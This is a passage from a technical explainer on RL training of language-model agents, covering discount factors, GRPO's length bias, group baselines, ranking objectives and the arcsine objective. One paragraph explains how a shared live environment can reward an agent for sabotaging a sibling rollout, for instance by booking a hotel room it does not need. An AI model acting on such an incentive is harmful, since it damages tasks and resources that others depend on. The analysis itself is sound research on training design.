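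Such a penalty brings back some of the original difficulty. Suppose the score counts only the final press but subtracts 0.05 for any test of the unknown button. For an agent that always uses the result well, testing is still worthwhile because it gains 0.11 before the penalty. For an agent that makes the best final choice in only a fraction $q$ of its runs, the gain is $0.11q$, which doesn't cover the penalty until $q$ reaches about 0.45. The penalty can therefore stop an untrained agent from ever learning to explore, even if exploring would be worthwhile after training.

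## Discounting and what replaces it

A discount factor below 1 means that the longer an agent spends exploring, the less its later rewards count. Agents trained without a discount still face time pressure from step limits, length penalties and, in many codebases, an averaging rule that changes how much weight long answers get.

### Three ways to read γ

The simplest reading of discounting is time preference, meaning that a reward now is worth more than the same reward later. At γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by about 1%, much like discounting money at a 1% interest rate.

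γ can also stand for the chance that the run continues. Suppose the environment ends the run with probability 1 − γ after every step, and the agent earns nothing afterwards. A reward $k$ steps away then arrives with probability $\gamma^k$, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return. The best policy under a discount of 0.99 is therefore the best policy for a world where every step carries a 1% risk of shutdown, even if the real environment has no such risk.

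The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the *effective horizon*. It is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 5 steps at γ = 0.8. Under the shutdown reading, it is the average length of a run. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, because the weights shrink gradually. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and one about 460 steps away keeps 1%.

On the third reading, discounting is a practical way to reduce noise. Take a bandit with 500 pulls, each of which succeeds half the time. Luck alone gives the undiscounted return a standard deviation of about 11, and a discount factor of γ = 0.99 cuts this to about 3.5. If an action improves only the next ten pulls, discounting makes its effect about three times as large relative to the noise. But if the action improves all 499 later pulls, discounting shrinks the effect more than the noise, and the ratio of effect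 to noise falls by about 40%. Exploration tends to have lasting effects, because a fact learned on the first pull stays useful until the end, so exploration benefits least from this use of γ.

### The discounts in early meta-RL

Duan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in all three families of RL² experiments: bandits, mazes, and small random environments with ten states and five actions. Their longest trials were much longer than the effective horizon of 100 steps. In the bandit experiments, the reward from the last of 500 pulls has a weight of $0.99^{499} \approx 0.007$. In the random environments, trials had up to 100 episodes of ten steps, and the reward from the last step has a weight of about 0.00004.

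These weights break the equivalence with cumulative regret that Duan and colleagues claim. With $\mu^*$ again as the best arm's average payout,

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \mu_{a_t} = \mu^* \sum_t \gamma^t - \sum_t \gamma^t(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}).$$

The agent can't affect the first term on the right, so maximising the discounted return minimises the *discounted* regret. Discounted and undiscounted regret can rank strategies differently. Suppose an agent can spend its first 10 pulls on a search that loses 0.5 per pull but raises the agent's success rate by 0.02 on the other 490. If all pulls count equally, the search loses 5 and gains 9.8. At γ = 0.99, it loses about 4.8 and gains 1.8, so the trained agent should skip it.

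RL² did worse against its rivals as trials got longer. With 10 pulls, it equalled or beat every other method at 5, 10 and 50 arms, but with 500 pulls it fell behind in all three cases. In the random environments, it averaged 156.2 over 10 episodes against 150.2 for the best alternative, but 1,913.7 over 100 episodes against 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues again point to the outer training, which they think gets harder as trials lengthen. However, a fixed horizon of 100 steps would produce the same pattern, and they didn't vary the discount.

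Wang and colleagues used a discount of 0.8 in two of their bandit tasks, but neither shows much about how such a short horizon affects exploration. In one task, a trial lasts only five pulls. One arm pays 5, nine arms pay 1, and an eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, where the exact amount identifies the arm that pays 5. The agent learned to pull the informative arm first. Even at γ = 0.8, this strategy has a discounted return of 12.4, compared with 6.8 for searching through the other ten arms. In the other task, two arms have success rates of $p$ and $1-p$, and $p$ drifts over time. Pulling either arm reveals the same amount about $p$, so the agent never has to give up reward to explore and should always pull the arm that currently looks better, whatever the discount.

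### Discounting a single final reward

With a terminal reward $R$ after $T$ steps, the discounted return of the whole rollout is $\gamma^{T-1}R$. If every rollout has the same length, discounting scales all the returns by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also cancel this factor. Discounting can therefore affect a terminal reward only through differences in rollout length.

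Discounting affects successes and failures differently. A failure that scores 0 still scores 0 after discounting, however long it took. If a developer scores failures at −1, a discount factor of 0.99 per step turns a failure at step 100 into −0.37, so an agent that is going to fail gets a higher return by failing later.

In the two-button problem, suppose the agent can either answer at once with the safe button, for an expected return of 0.6, or test the unknown button first, for $0.71\gamma$. Testing has the higher expected return when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.6/0.71, or about 0.845. If the test takes $n$ extra steps, the condition becomes $0.71\gamma^n > 0.6$.

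| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Longest test that still pays (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 5 | none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 16 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 168 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1,683 |

When γ is close to 1, the test has to fit into about one sixth of the effective horizon. A test with a smaller benefit would have to be even shorter. Without discounting, there is no such limit.

### Tokens, turns and episodes

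The effect of these discount factors depends on what counts as a step. In a bandit, a step is one pull. For a language-model agent, it could be a token, a *turn* (one response from the model, followed by the tool's result), or a whole episode. At γ = 0.9999 per token, the test above is no longer worthwhile if it takes more than about 1,680 extra tokens, which an agent can easily use on some reasoning and a few tool calls. At γ = 0.9999 per turn, one extra turn lowers the expected return only from 0.71 to 0.7099. The per-turn discount is the per-token discount raised to the power of the turn's length in tokens, so if turns average 500 tokens, 0.9999 per token is about 0.95 per turn.

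The clock also determines what the agent should use sparingly. With a token clock, reasoning reduces the reward but waiting doesn't, so a tool call that runs for an hour reduces it no more than one that returns at once. Reading tool outputs may not reduce it either, since *VETTA* (2026), a method with separate discounts for turns and tokens, doesn't count their tokens. A turn clock doesn't discount for reasoning within a turn, and it favours packing several queries into one call. An episode clock discounts only for starting another attempt. Like *VETTA*, *When Greedy Wins* (2025), which trains language models on bandits, sets one discount within turns and another between them.

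Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) tested turn discounts in a guessing game in *GEM*, a collection of training environments for agents. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, to find a hidden number from 1 to 50. After each wrong guess, the environment indicates whether the number is higher or lower, so the fastest strategy is binary search, which needs at most six guesses. Smaller discount factors led to fewer turns. In a sample game, the agent trained at γ = 0.9 found its number in six guesses: 25, 12, 18, 21, 23 and 22. The agent trained at γ = 0.999 used all ten guesses, including one repeat, without finding its number.

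Liu and colleagues' explanation, that the agent trained at γ = 0.999 had no incentive to finish early, is incomplete. Binary search is the best policy at both γ = 0.999 and γ = 0.9, and failing to find the number forfeits the reward even at γ = 1. But training favours speed much more strongly at 0.9. Winning on turn 5 instead of turn 10 raises the return by 69% at γ = 0.9 and by 0.5% at γ = 0.999, and the smaller difference is easy to lose in the noise of sampled games.

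They also argue that this incentive is incompatible with GRPO, which treats an agent's whole interaction as one action. This fixes γ at 1, so developers tune the maximum number of turns instead. But a developer can still add the incentive by multiplying each rollout's final score by $\gamma^T$ before comparing it with the rest of the group.

### Accuracy first, then length

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, did this for maths answers, and worked out what such a discount should do. Let $p$ be a policy's success rate, $L$ the average length of its successful rollouts, and $\varepsilon = 1 - \gamma$. For a terminal reward of 1 or 0, they expand the discounted objective around γ = 1:

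$$J_\gamma = p\,\big(1 - \varepsilon(L-1)\big) + \text{error}, \qquad |\text{error}| \le \tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)(H-2)\,\varepsilon^2,$$

where $H$ is the maximum length. As ε shrinks, the success rate dominates. Length matters only between policies that succeed equally often, and there the shorter one wins.

A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is the best available for every γ close enough to 1. Ayoub and colleagues use the expansion to prove that such a policy has the highest success rate and, among policies with that success rate, the shortest successful rollouts. They also prove that, for a finite set of policies, the discounted optimum stays the same for all γ above some threshold. In the two-button choice, that threshold is the 0.845 found above, so an agent trained with a lower γ should give up accuracy to answer sooner instead of testing the button.

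They conclude that accuracy and brevity don't conflict until answers become shorter than some limit that depends on the problem. The theorem shows only that discounting can remove length that contributes nothing to accuracy, not that the most accurate policy is short. How close to 1 γ has to be depends on the accuracy and length of the competing strategies. If one strategy succeeds 80% of the time in 400 tokens and another 79% of the time in 200, the less accurate one scores higher under the discounted objective unless γ exceeds about 0.99994. Their general bound on the threshold depends on the number of possible states. For a language model, the states are all possible token sequences, so the bound gives no usable value.

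In practice, they searched for γ. They first tuned GRPO without a discount, then lowered γ as far as they could without losing training accuracy. The reward was

$$R(\tau) = \gamma^{K(\tau)}\, r^{e}(\tau) + r^{f}(\tau),$$

where $r^e$ scores correctness, $r^f$ scores formatting and $K$ counts only the reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes left out required formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised drift from a recent copy of the model, since a model that shortens its answers too quickly can forget how to reason. Discounted models produce fewer tokens per rollout, so where this mattered they adjusted the number of rollouts to give both versions a similar amount of training data.

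| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 (%) | Accuracy, discounted (%) | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
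| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

Discounting shortened answers by 13% to 43%, and accuracy mostly stayed within about a percentage point. The GSM8K and MATH figures are fairly reliable because they average three training runs with ten evaluation seeds each. The larger accuracy gains are less reliable. Phi-4's improvement on AIME, for example, amounts to fewer than two of the 30 problems.

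The way γ was chosen partly explains the match in accuracy. For each model and dataset, the paper reports the discounted setting with the shortest answers among those whose training accuracy at least matched the undiscounted run's. The experiments therefore show that a safe γ exists for these models and tests, not that any value is safe. For Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, lowering γ kept shortening the answers but eventually reduced accuracy too.

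These models also had no tools, so discounting removed only tokens spent reasoning about a fully stated problem. The experiment can't show whether discounting would also preserve the useful queries of an agent that has to discover facts by acting.

Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting. This is nearly right for successful rollouts, but the two differ when success is unlikely. A penalty can make quitting with a score of 0 better than a small chance of success, which a discount alone never does. Suppose an agent can stop now with a score of 0 or work for another 1,000 tokens for a 5% chance of success. A discount of 0.9999 per token makes the attempt worth about 0.045, so the agent should continue. A penalty of 0.0001 per token makes it worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the agent should quit.

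### Time pressure at γ = 1

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, which means they don't discount rewards. It describes a lower γ as a largely unexplored way to control length.

The most common substitute for discounting is a length limit, with full reward for any success within it and none for a later one. The two-button agent can then test for as long as it likes, provided it is sure to finish within the limit. Developers can lower the limit to push the agent to finish sooner. Yang and colleagues describe a method called ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and lowers that limit from one round of training to the next.

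Context length can also limit the number of steps in a rollout. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), a web research agent, averages 23 steps per task. Without memory management, such an agent can fill its context within 10 steps. The company built a system that keeps important information and discards unneeded documents, which allowed rollouts of more than 50 steps. In an early comparison, a model trained with this system took 30% more steps, gathered more information and performed better, so some of the earlier agent's brevity had come from its limited memory rather than its reward.

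Length penalties are more gradual. LCPO puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. LEASH raises its penalty when answers exceed the target and relaxes it when they are shorter. DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, penalises responses only above a set length, and the penalty grows with the overrun. It does not penalise exploration below that length, so its penalty is much closer to a soft limit than to a discount.

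Some agent recipes have brought back discounting, usually by turn. In training Kimi-Researcher, Moonshot AI gives step $i$ of a correct trajectory the reward $r\gamma^{T-i}$, where $r$ is the outcome reward and $T$ the number of steps. If γ were 0.95, the first action would get 0.63 of the outcome reward in a correct ten-step run and 0.38 in a correct twenty-step run, while the last action would get the full reward in both. The gradient of a discounted score would instead give every action in a run the same reduced credit, $\gamma^{T-1}r$. Moonshot AI says the decay encourages shorter, more efficient exploration, but gives neither the value of γ nor a comparison without the decay.

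*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) scores individual turns and discounts the scores of later turns when it computes a turn's return. Because rewards can arrive during the rollout, γ affects more than length. It also makes a turn's own score count for more than the later successes that turn helps bring about, as it did in RL².

### An averaging rule that favours long failures

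GRPO also applies a form of time pressure outside its reward. It averages over each rollout's tokens first, so every token carries the rollout's advantage divided by the rollout's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) points out that this favours shorter rollouts among successes and longer ones among failures.

In a group with one success and three failures, each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If a failed rollout has 500 tokens, the update lowers each token's probability with a weight of about 0.0012. If it has 5,000 tokens, the weight is a tenth of that. A coding agent's run that makes useless tool calls until it reaches its limit is therefore penalized much less per token than a run that fails quickly. Among successful runs, short ones are reinforced more per token than long ones.

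The effect on the objective is easier to see without the standard deviation and with a fixed baseline $b$. The average update then follows the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R - b}{|y|}\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response. Dividing by length is thus a kind of discount, with $1/|y|$ in place of $\gamma^{|y|}$. Unlike an ordinary discount on a reward of 1 or 0, it also shrinks failures, because subtracting the baseline has made them negative. A failure that runs on long enough costs almost nothing. The baseline also stops being neutral, since the model's own actions determine the length that divides it.

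If success is unrelated to length and $b$ equals the success rate, $R - b$ averages zero at every length, so there is no net push towards longer or shorter answers. The size of the bias therefore depends on which answers fail. Dividing by length strengthens the push towards longer answers when short answers fail more often, and weakens the push towards shorter answers when long ones do.

To remove the bias, Liu and colleagues divide by a constant, such as the maximum response length. They call this version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer at first in both cases, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and produced much shorter incorrect answers on the test sets. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison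 doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by a constant.

Other measurements vary. *R²PO* (2026) reports that GRPO lengthened incorrect answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212, but it tested only 100 GSM8K questions. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), incorrect answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base became considerably longer than correct ones under GRPO's averaging. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the bias minor in GRPO because the contributions of successes and failures roughly balance. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. GSPO's clipping leaves mostly successes to learn from, so the same division by length makes responses progressively shorter.

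Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, dispute Liu and colleagues' explanation. They argue that a longer response also adds more terms to the sum, so length affects both the numerator and the denominator. That is true, but an unbiased policy gradient gives every token the full advantage, so the sum should grow with length, and dividing by length cancels that growth. Their own explanation is that a negative advantage makes the token that ends the response less likely. This can also happen, with or without the division.

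Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer scored −0.5. The undiscounted objective did not favor any length, yet the training loss fell as responses grew longer. They attribute this to PPO's usual settings, which average the loss over the response and give a long failure a lower loss than a short one. GRPO would get no learning signal from the reward on such problems, since all the scores are identical.

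They also report that incorrect answers are usually longer. On a set of 500 MATH problems, a similar model averaged 11,519 tokens when wrong and 3,518 when right. This is weaker evidence of a training bias, because harder problems tend to produce both longer answers and more mistakes.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, makes updates noisier. DAPO keeps a division but uses the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has equal weight before it is multiplied by its advantage. Liu and colleagues also found division by response length in five open-source implementations of PPO, even though PPO's formula doesn't contain it, so one has to read the code that computes the loss to find out whether a model trained under this pressure.

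## Comparing each attempt with the group average

In GRPO, a rollout's advantage depends on how well the other rollouts in its group did. If training only subtracts the group's average reward, the average has no effect on the expected update, and the model is still trained to succeed at the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide to this kind of training, compares GRPO to grading on a curve, where a student gains when classmates do badly. That comparison suggests that the model is trained to do better than its other attempts rather than to succeed at the task, which is not the case when only the average is subtracted.

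### Why the average cancels

Take a prompt $x$, a rollout $y$, and a number $b$ that doesn't depend on $y$. Subtracting $b$ from the reward changes the expected update by minus this amount:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

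The number $b$ can also be random, as long as it is independent of $y$ given the prompt, because the calculation then holds for every value of $b$. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the scores of the other rollouts meet this condition because each rollout is a separate sample.

For example, suppose a model gives the correct answer A (reward 1) with probability 0.25 and the wrong answer B (reward 0) otherwise. One weight controls the choice, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.75 for A and −0.25 for B. With no baseline, the average push on the weight is 0.25 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.1875. With a baseline of 0.9, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.1 and a wrong one has −0.9, so the average push is 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1875 again. A higher group average lowers both advantages by the same amount, so the difference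 between them is still 1.

### Counting a rollout in its own average

The proof doesn't quite cover GRPO, because its average includes the rollout under evaluation. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) averages only the others:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j, \qquad R_i - \bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

The second equation shows that including the rollout's own score in the average multiplies its advantage by $(G-1)/G$. With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the RLOO advantages are 1 for the success and −1/3 for each failure. Subtracting the full average gives 0.75 and −0.25, which are the RLOO advantages times 0.75. The factor is 0.875 for a group of eight and 0.984 for a group of 64. Since the factor is the same for every rollout in the group, the expected gradient shrinks but keeps its direction, and a slightly higher learning rate compensates.

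The factor matters more if training compares rollouts turn by turn. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trains models to write GPU code over several turns, derives a factor of $1 - 1/N$ for $N$ rollouts compared at the same turn. If eight rollouts reach the second turn but only two reach the sixth, the factor falls from 0.875 to 0.5, so late turns get less weight. Comparing each rollout with the average of the others removes this distortion.

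*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias only in groups that contain both successes and failures, so it does not contradict the proof. Suppose a model solves a prompt 10% of the time. About 57% of its groups of eight are mixed, and the average success rate in those groups is 17.6%, so their baseline is higher than the true rate. Nearly all of the other 43% consist of eight failures, with a baseline of 0. Averaged over all groups, the error is zero, as Yang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

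Uniform groups contribute nothing to the update, so replacing them with groups from new prompts only makes the expected update larger. Resampling the *same* prompt until it produces a mixed group would change the weighting between prompts. A prompt with a 10% success rate would count 1.76 times as much, and one with a 1% success rate about 13 times as much. The remedy in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* gives hard prompts more weight, which improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. This reweighting is better understood as a choice to emphasise hard prompts than as the correction of an error in the plain gradient.

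The proof also assumes that the rollouts come from the weights being updated. Training often reuses rollouts for several updates and clips the probability ratios, which introduces bias. For a simplified form of clipping, Han and Hu show that the bias term depends on the rollout's own reward and not on its siblings' rewards. This kind of bias therefore doesn't reward a model for outscoring its siblings.

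### What siblings share

Siblings always share a prompt, and they may also share the environment's random seed and the hidden task. In agent training, the prompt usually comes with a specific environment, such as a repository with a known bug. *ROSE* (2026), a system for running such training, starts all the environments in a group from the same initial state. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trains agents in environments whose parameters they can discover only by probing. It runs 16 rollouts in each environment, so all siblings face the same hidden values. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ORBIT, a method that also samples each group on one hidden task and subtracts the group's average.

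The group average then reflects information that the learner doesn't have. In the two-button problem with reward only for the final press, an agent that tests the unknown button and uses the result well succeeds 87% of the time if the button is good and 55% if it is bad. The average of the other attempts in its group will be near one of these figures, so it partly reveals whether the group's button is good or bad.

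The gradient is still unbiased. The policy chooses each action $a$ from the history $h$ alone, so for a given history its action probabilities are the same whatever the hidden task is. For any baseline $b$ computed from the hidden task or the siblings' scores,

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\; b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = 0.$$

The agent therefore can't learn from the update to act on facts that it hasn't yet discovered. Suppose that always playing safe succeeds 60% of the time. Compared with that, testing gains 0.27 if the button is good and loses 0.05 if it is bad, so the update makes testing more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. The agent can't tell these cases apart before it acts, so the two effects average to (0.27 − 0.05)/2 = 0.11. This equals 0.71 − 0.60, the gain from testing for an agent that doesn't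 know which button it has.

Sharing the hidden task within a group also reduces noise. In this example, for an agent that always tests and groups of eight, the variance of the RLOO advantages is 0.235 when each attempt has its own hidden task and 0.206 when all eight share one. The shared task lowers the variance because the baseline removes the effect of getting a good or bad button by luck.

The reduction in variance can be much larger when luck affects the result more. In *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to assign incoming jobs to two servers. A burst of large jobs could make a good assignment look bad. They proved that a baseline may use the whole sequence of arrivals, including future ones, as long as the agent's actions don't affect the arrivals. In their experiment, such a baseline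 lowered the variance of the gradient by a factor of 50 and raised the test reward by 33%.

Some groups share even more of the environment's randomness. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) trains a policy to choose the order in which an image generator works. All rollouts in a group get the same starting canvas and generator noise, so their rewards differ only because of the order chosen. The policy must still sample its actions with different random numbers in each rollout, because otherwise all rollouts would be identical and every advantage would be zero.

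Siblings also need separate copies of the environment. Suppose two agents book rooms from the same live hotel system, and one can take the last room, which the other needs. Taking it lowers the sibling's score and therefore the baseline, which raises the first agent's advantage even if it has no use for the room. Because the baseline depends on the agent's actions, the proof fails, and training rewards the agent for sabotaging its sibling.

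### Compared with a meta-RL critic

The critic in classic meta-RL takes only the learner's history as input, so its prediction changes with each discovery but can't reflect anything the learner doesn't know about the hidden task. A group average stays the same throughout an attempt and reflects the hidden task, including what the learner hasn't discovered. The table shows the ideal values of each baseline for an agent that always tests the unknown button and uses the result well.

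| Baseline | Before the test | After a successful test | After a failed test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group average, button good | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Group average, button bad | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Critic with the history | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Critic with history and hidden task, button good | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Critic with history and hidden task, button bad | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

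The last two rows describe a *privileged* critic, which receives information during training that the policy doesn't have. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) shows that a critic with both the history and the hidden state leaves the policy gradient unbiased. The history matters because the agent's future actions depend on it. If the button is bad, for instance, the agent's chance of success is 0.10 after a lucky test and 0.60 after a failed one. A critic with only the hidden state would predict the same return in both cases, which can bias training when its predictions replace part of the actual return. A group average avoids this problem because training only subtracts it from the actual return.

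Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) describe the leave-one-out average in *Le Critique* as a privileged critic that needs no training. They also trained privileged critics for a 4-billion-parameter language model. In one experiment, the model predicted the inputs or outputs of programs, and the critic received the other three responses in the group with their rewards. This critic beat the group average, while an ordinary critic did slightly worse than the average. The largest gain over an ordinary critic came in a Sudoku task where the model filled one cell per turn and the critic had the solved grid. Each comparison used only two or three training runs. The critics affected the policy only by reducing noise, so the gains didn't come from a different objective.

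*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gives a critic the reference answers to maths problems. This privileged information differs from knowledge of a hidden task because the prompt already determines the answer. An ideal critic could work out the answer by reasoning, but it couldn't work out whether the untested button is good. When the critic had the answers, the model's training reward rose faster, but its score on AIME 2025 peaked earlier, which the paper interprets as a greater risk of overfitting. Even an unbiased baseline can therefore affect what a model learns from a limited set of problems.

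### When comparison becomes competition

Siblings do change the objective if their results enter the reward in a way that doesn't cancel. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, discard the size of the rewards and use only their order. The best rollout in a group gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. If $n_i$ siblings score higher than rollout $i$, its advantage is

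$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,n_i}{G-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A_i \mid y_i] = 2 - 4\,\Pr(\text{a fresh sibling scores higher than } y_i).$$

If scores are replaced by ranks, training rewards a rollout for outscoring the current model's other attempts, regardless of the margin. Suppose a model can write a dependable summary that always scores 0.6, or a risky one that scores 0.7 in 60% of cases and 0 otherwise. The risky summary averages 0.42, but it beats the dependable one 60% of the time. If ties are broken at random, the risky summary is always 10 percentage points more likely than the dependable one to beat another attempt, whatever mix of the two the model currently produces. Ranking therefore pushes the model towards risky summaries, while subtracting the group average pushes it towards dependable ones.

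This conflict disappears with pass-or-fail rewards. If the success rate is $p$ and ties are again broken at random, a successful attempt beats a sibling with probability $1 - p/2$, and a failed attempt does so with probability $(1-p)/2$. The difference is one half for any $p$, so ranking the attempts favors success just as the reward itself does.

Choi and colleagues designed GOPO for summaries and chat, where a learned reward model is better at ordering responses than at measuring their quality. In their experiments with three sizes of Qwen3, GOPO achieved higher average reward-model scores than GRPO, so the conflict in the summary example didn't prevent an overall gain. However, in groups of eight, the root mean square of GOPO's advantages is about 30% larger than that of GRPO's, so ranking wasn't the only change.

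Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that when GRPO uses groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher-scoring rollout an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the gap between their scores.

Other methods have a language model judge the rollouts against each other. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed *ArenaRL* for agent tasks without a single correct answer, such as travel planning. They found that when the judge scored good rollouts one at a time, the scores differed by no more than the judge's own noise. In the round-robin version, a rollout's score is the share of its siblings that it beats. The expected score is the chance of beating a fresh attempt by the current model, so ties aside, the score rewards the same thing as ranking. A round-robin of eight rollouts takes 28 comparisons, so they also use a knockout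 tournament, which takes seven comparisons with a reference rollout to set the seeding and seven more to run the bracket.

These contests can still improve absolute quality, because a better report usually beats a worse one. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used tournaments to train a 7-billion-parameter research agent. The agent's best version scored 55.1 on Deep Research Bench, compared with 41.2 for GRPO with separate rubric scores and 50.6 for a full round-robin. Other tournament settings scored as low as 46.0. These results used the same judge model for training and evaluation. The tournament reward couldn't show the improvement during training, because the agent's opponents improved along with it.

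Best-of-$k$ objectives reward a group for its best result, which makes siblings a team. In the version that Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) describe in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, a rollout's credit is the amount by which it raises the group's maximum:

$$A_i = \max_j R_j - \max_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

With pass-or-fail rewards, a success gets credit only if every other attempt in its group fails. If a single policy has success rate $p$ on a prompt, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) shows that the gradient of this probability is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For $k = 8$, this factor is 3.83 at a 10% success rate and 0.06 at 50%, so training concentrates on prompts that the model rarely solves.

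If siblings also share a hidden task, the best behaviour changes too. Suppose a prize is in box A with probability 0.6 and in box B otherwise, and each rollout may open one box. For a single attempt, the agent should always open A. If two siblings search for the same prize and only the better result counts, each should open A 60% of the time. The chance that at least one sibling finds the prize rises from 0.60 to 0.76, while each sibling's chance falls from 0.60 to 0.52. If each sibling had a separately hidden prize, always opening A would still be best.

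Mahajan and colleagues encourage this division of labour by training a separate small set of weights for each of five team members. On Sudoku, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeded rose from 74.2% with a single policy to 80.3% with the team. Only 6% of the puzzles were solved by all five members, while 44% were solved by exactly one.

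## Dividing by the group's spread

Unlike subtracting the group's average, dividing by its standard deviation changes the objective. For success-or-failure rewards, the new objective has the same best policy as the plain success rate if the model can learn to solve every prompt every time. The two objectives can favour different behaviour when one prompt stands for several hidden tasks and no strategy always succeeds at all of them.

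### The arcsine objective

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the formula for large groups. Let $p$ be the model's probability of success on a prompt. A reward of 1 or 0 then has mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and a large enough group reproduces both almost exactly. The average update is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_y\left[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

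The first step holds because the term with the subtracted $p$ averages to zero, leaving the ordinary policy gradient of the success rate. The second follows from the chain rule, since the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Training with the division therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, while training without it maximises the average of $p$.

The arcsine curve is steep at both ends and flattest in the middle. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, it rises by 0.006 for an improvement from 0.50 to 0.51 and by 0.027, about four times as much, for an improvement from 0.98 to 0.99.

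Other ways of weighting rollouts give other curves. Fine-tuning only on the correct answers in each group approximately maximises $\log p$, and dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation approximately maximises the log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these curves to $p$ itself.

### Small groups and silent groups

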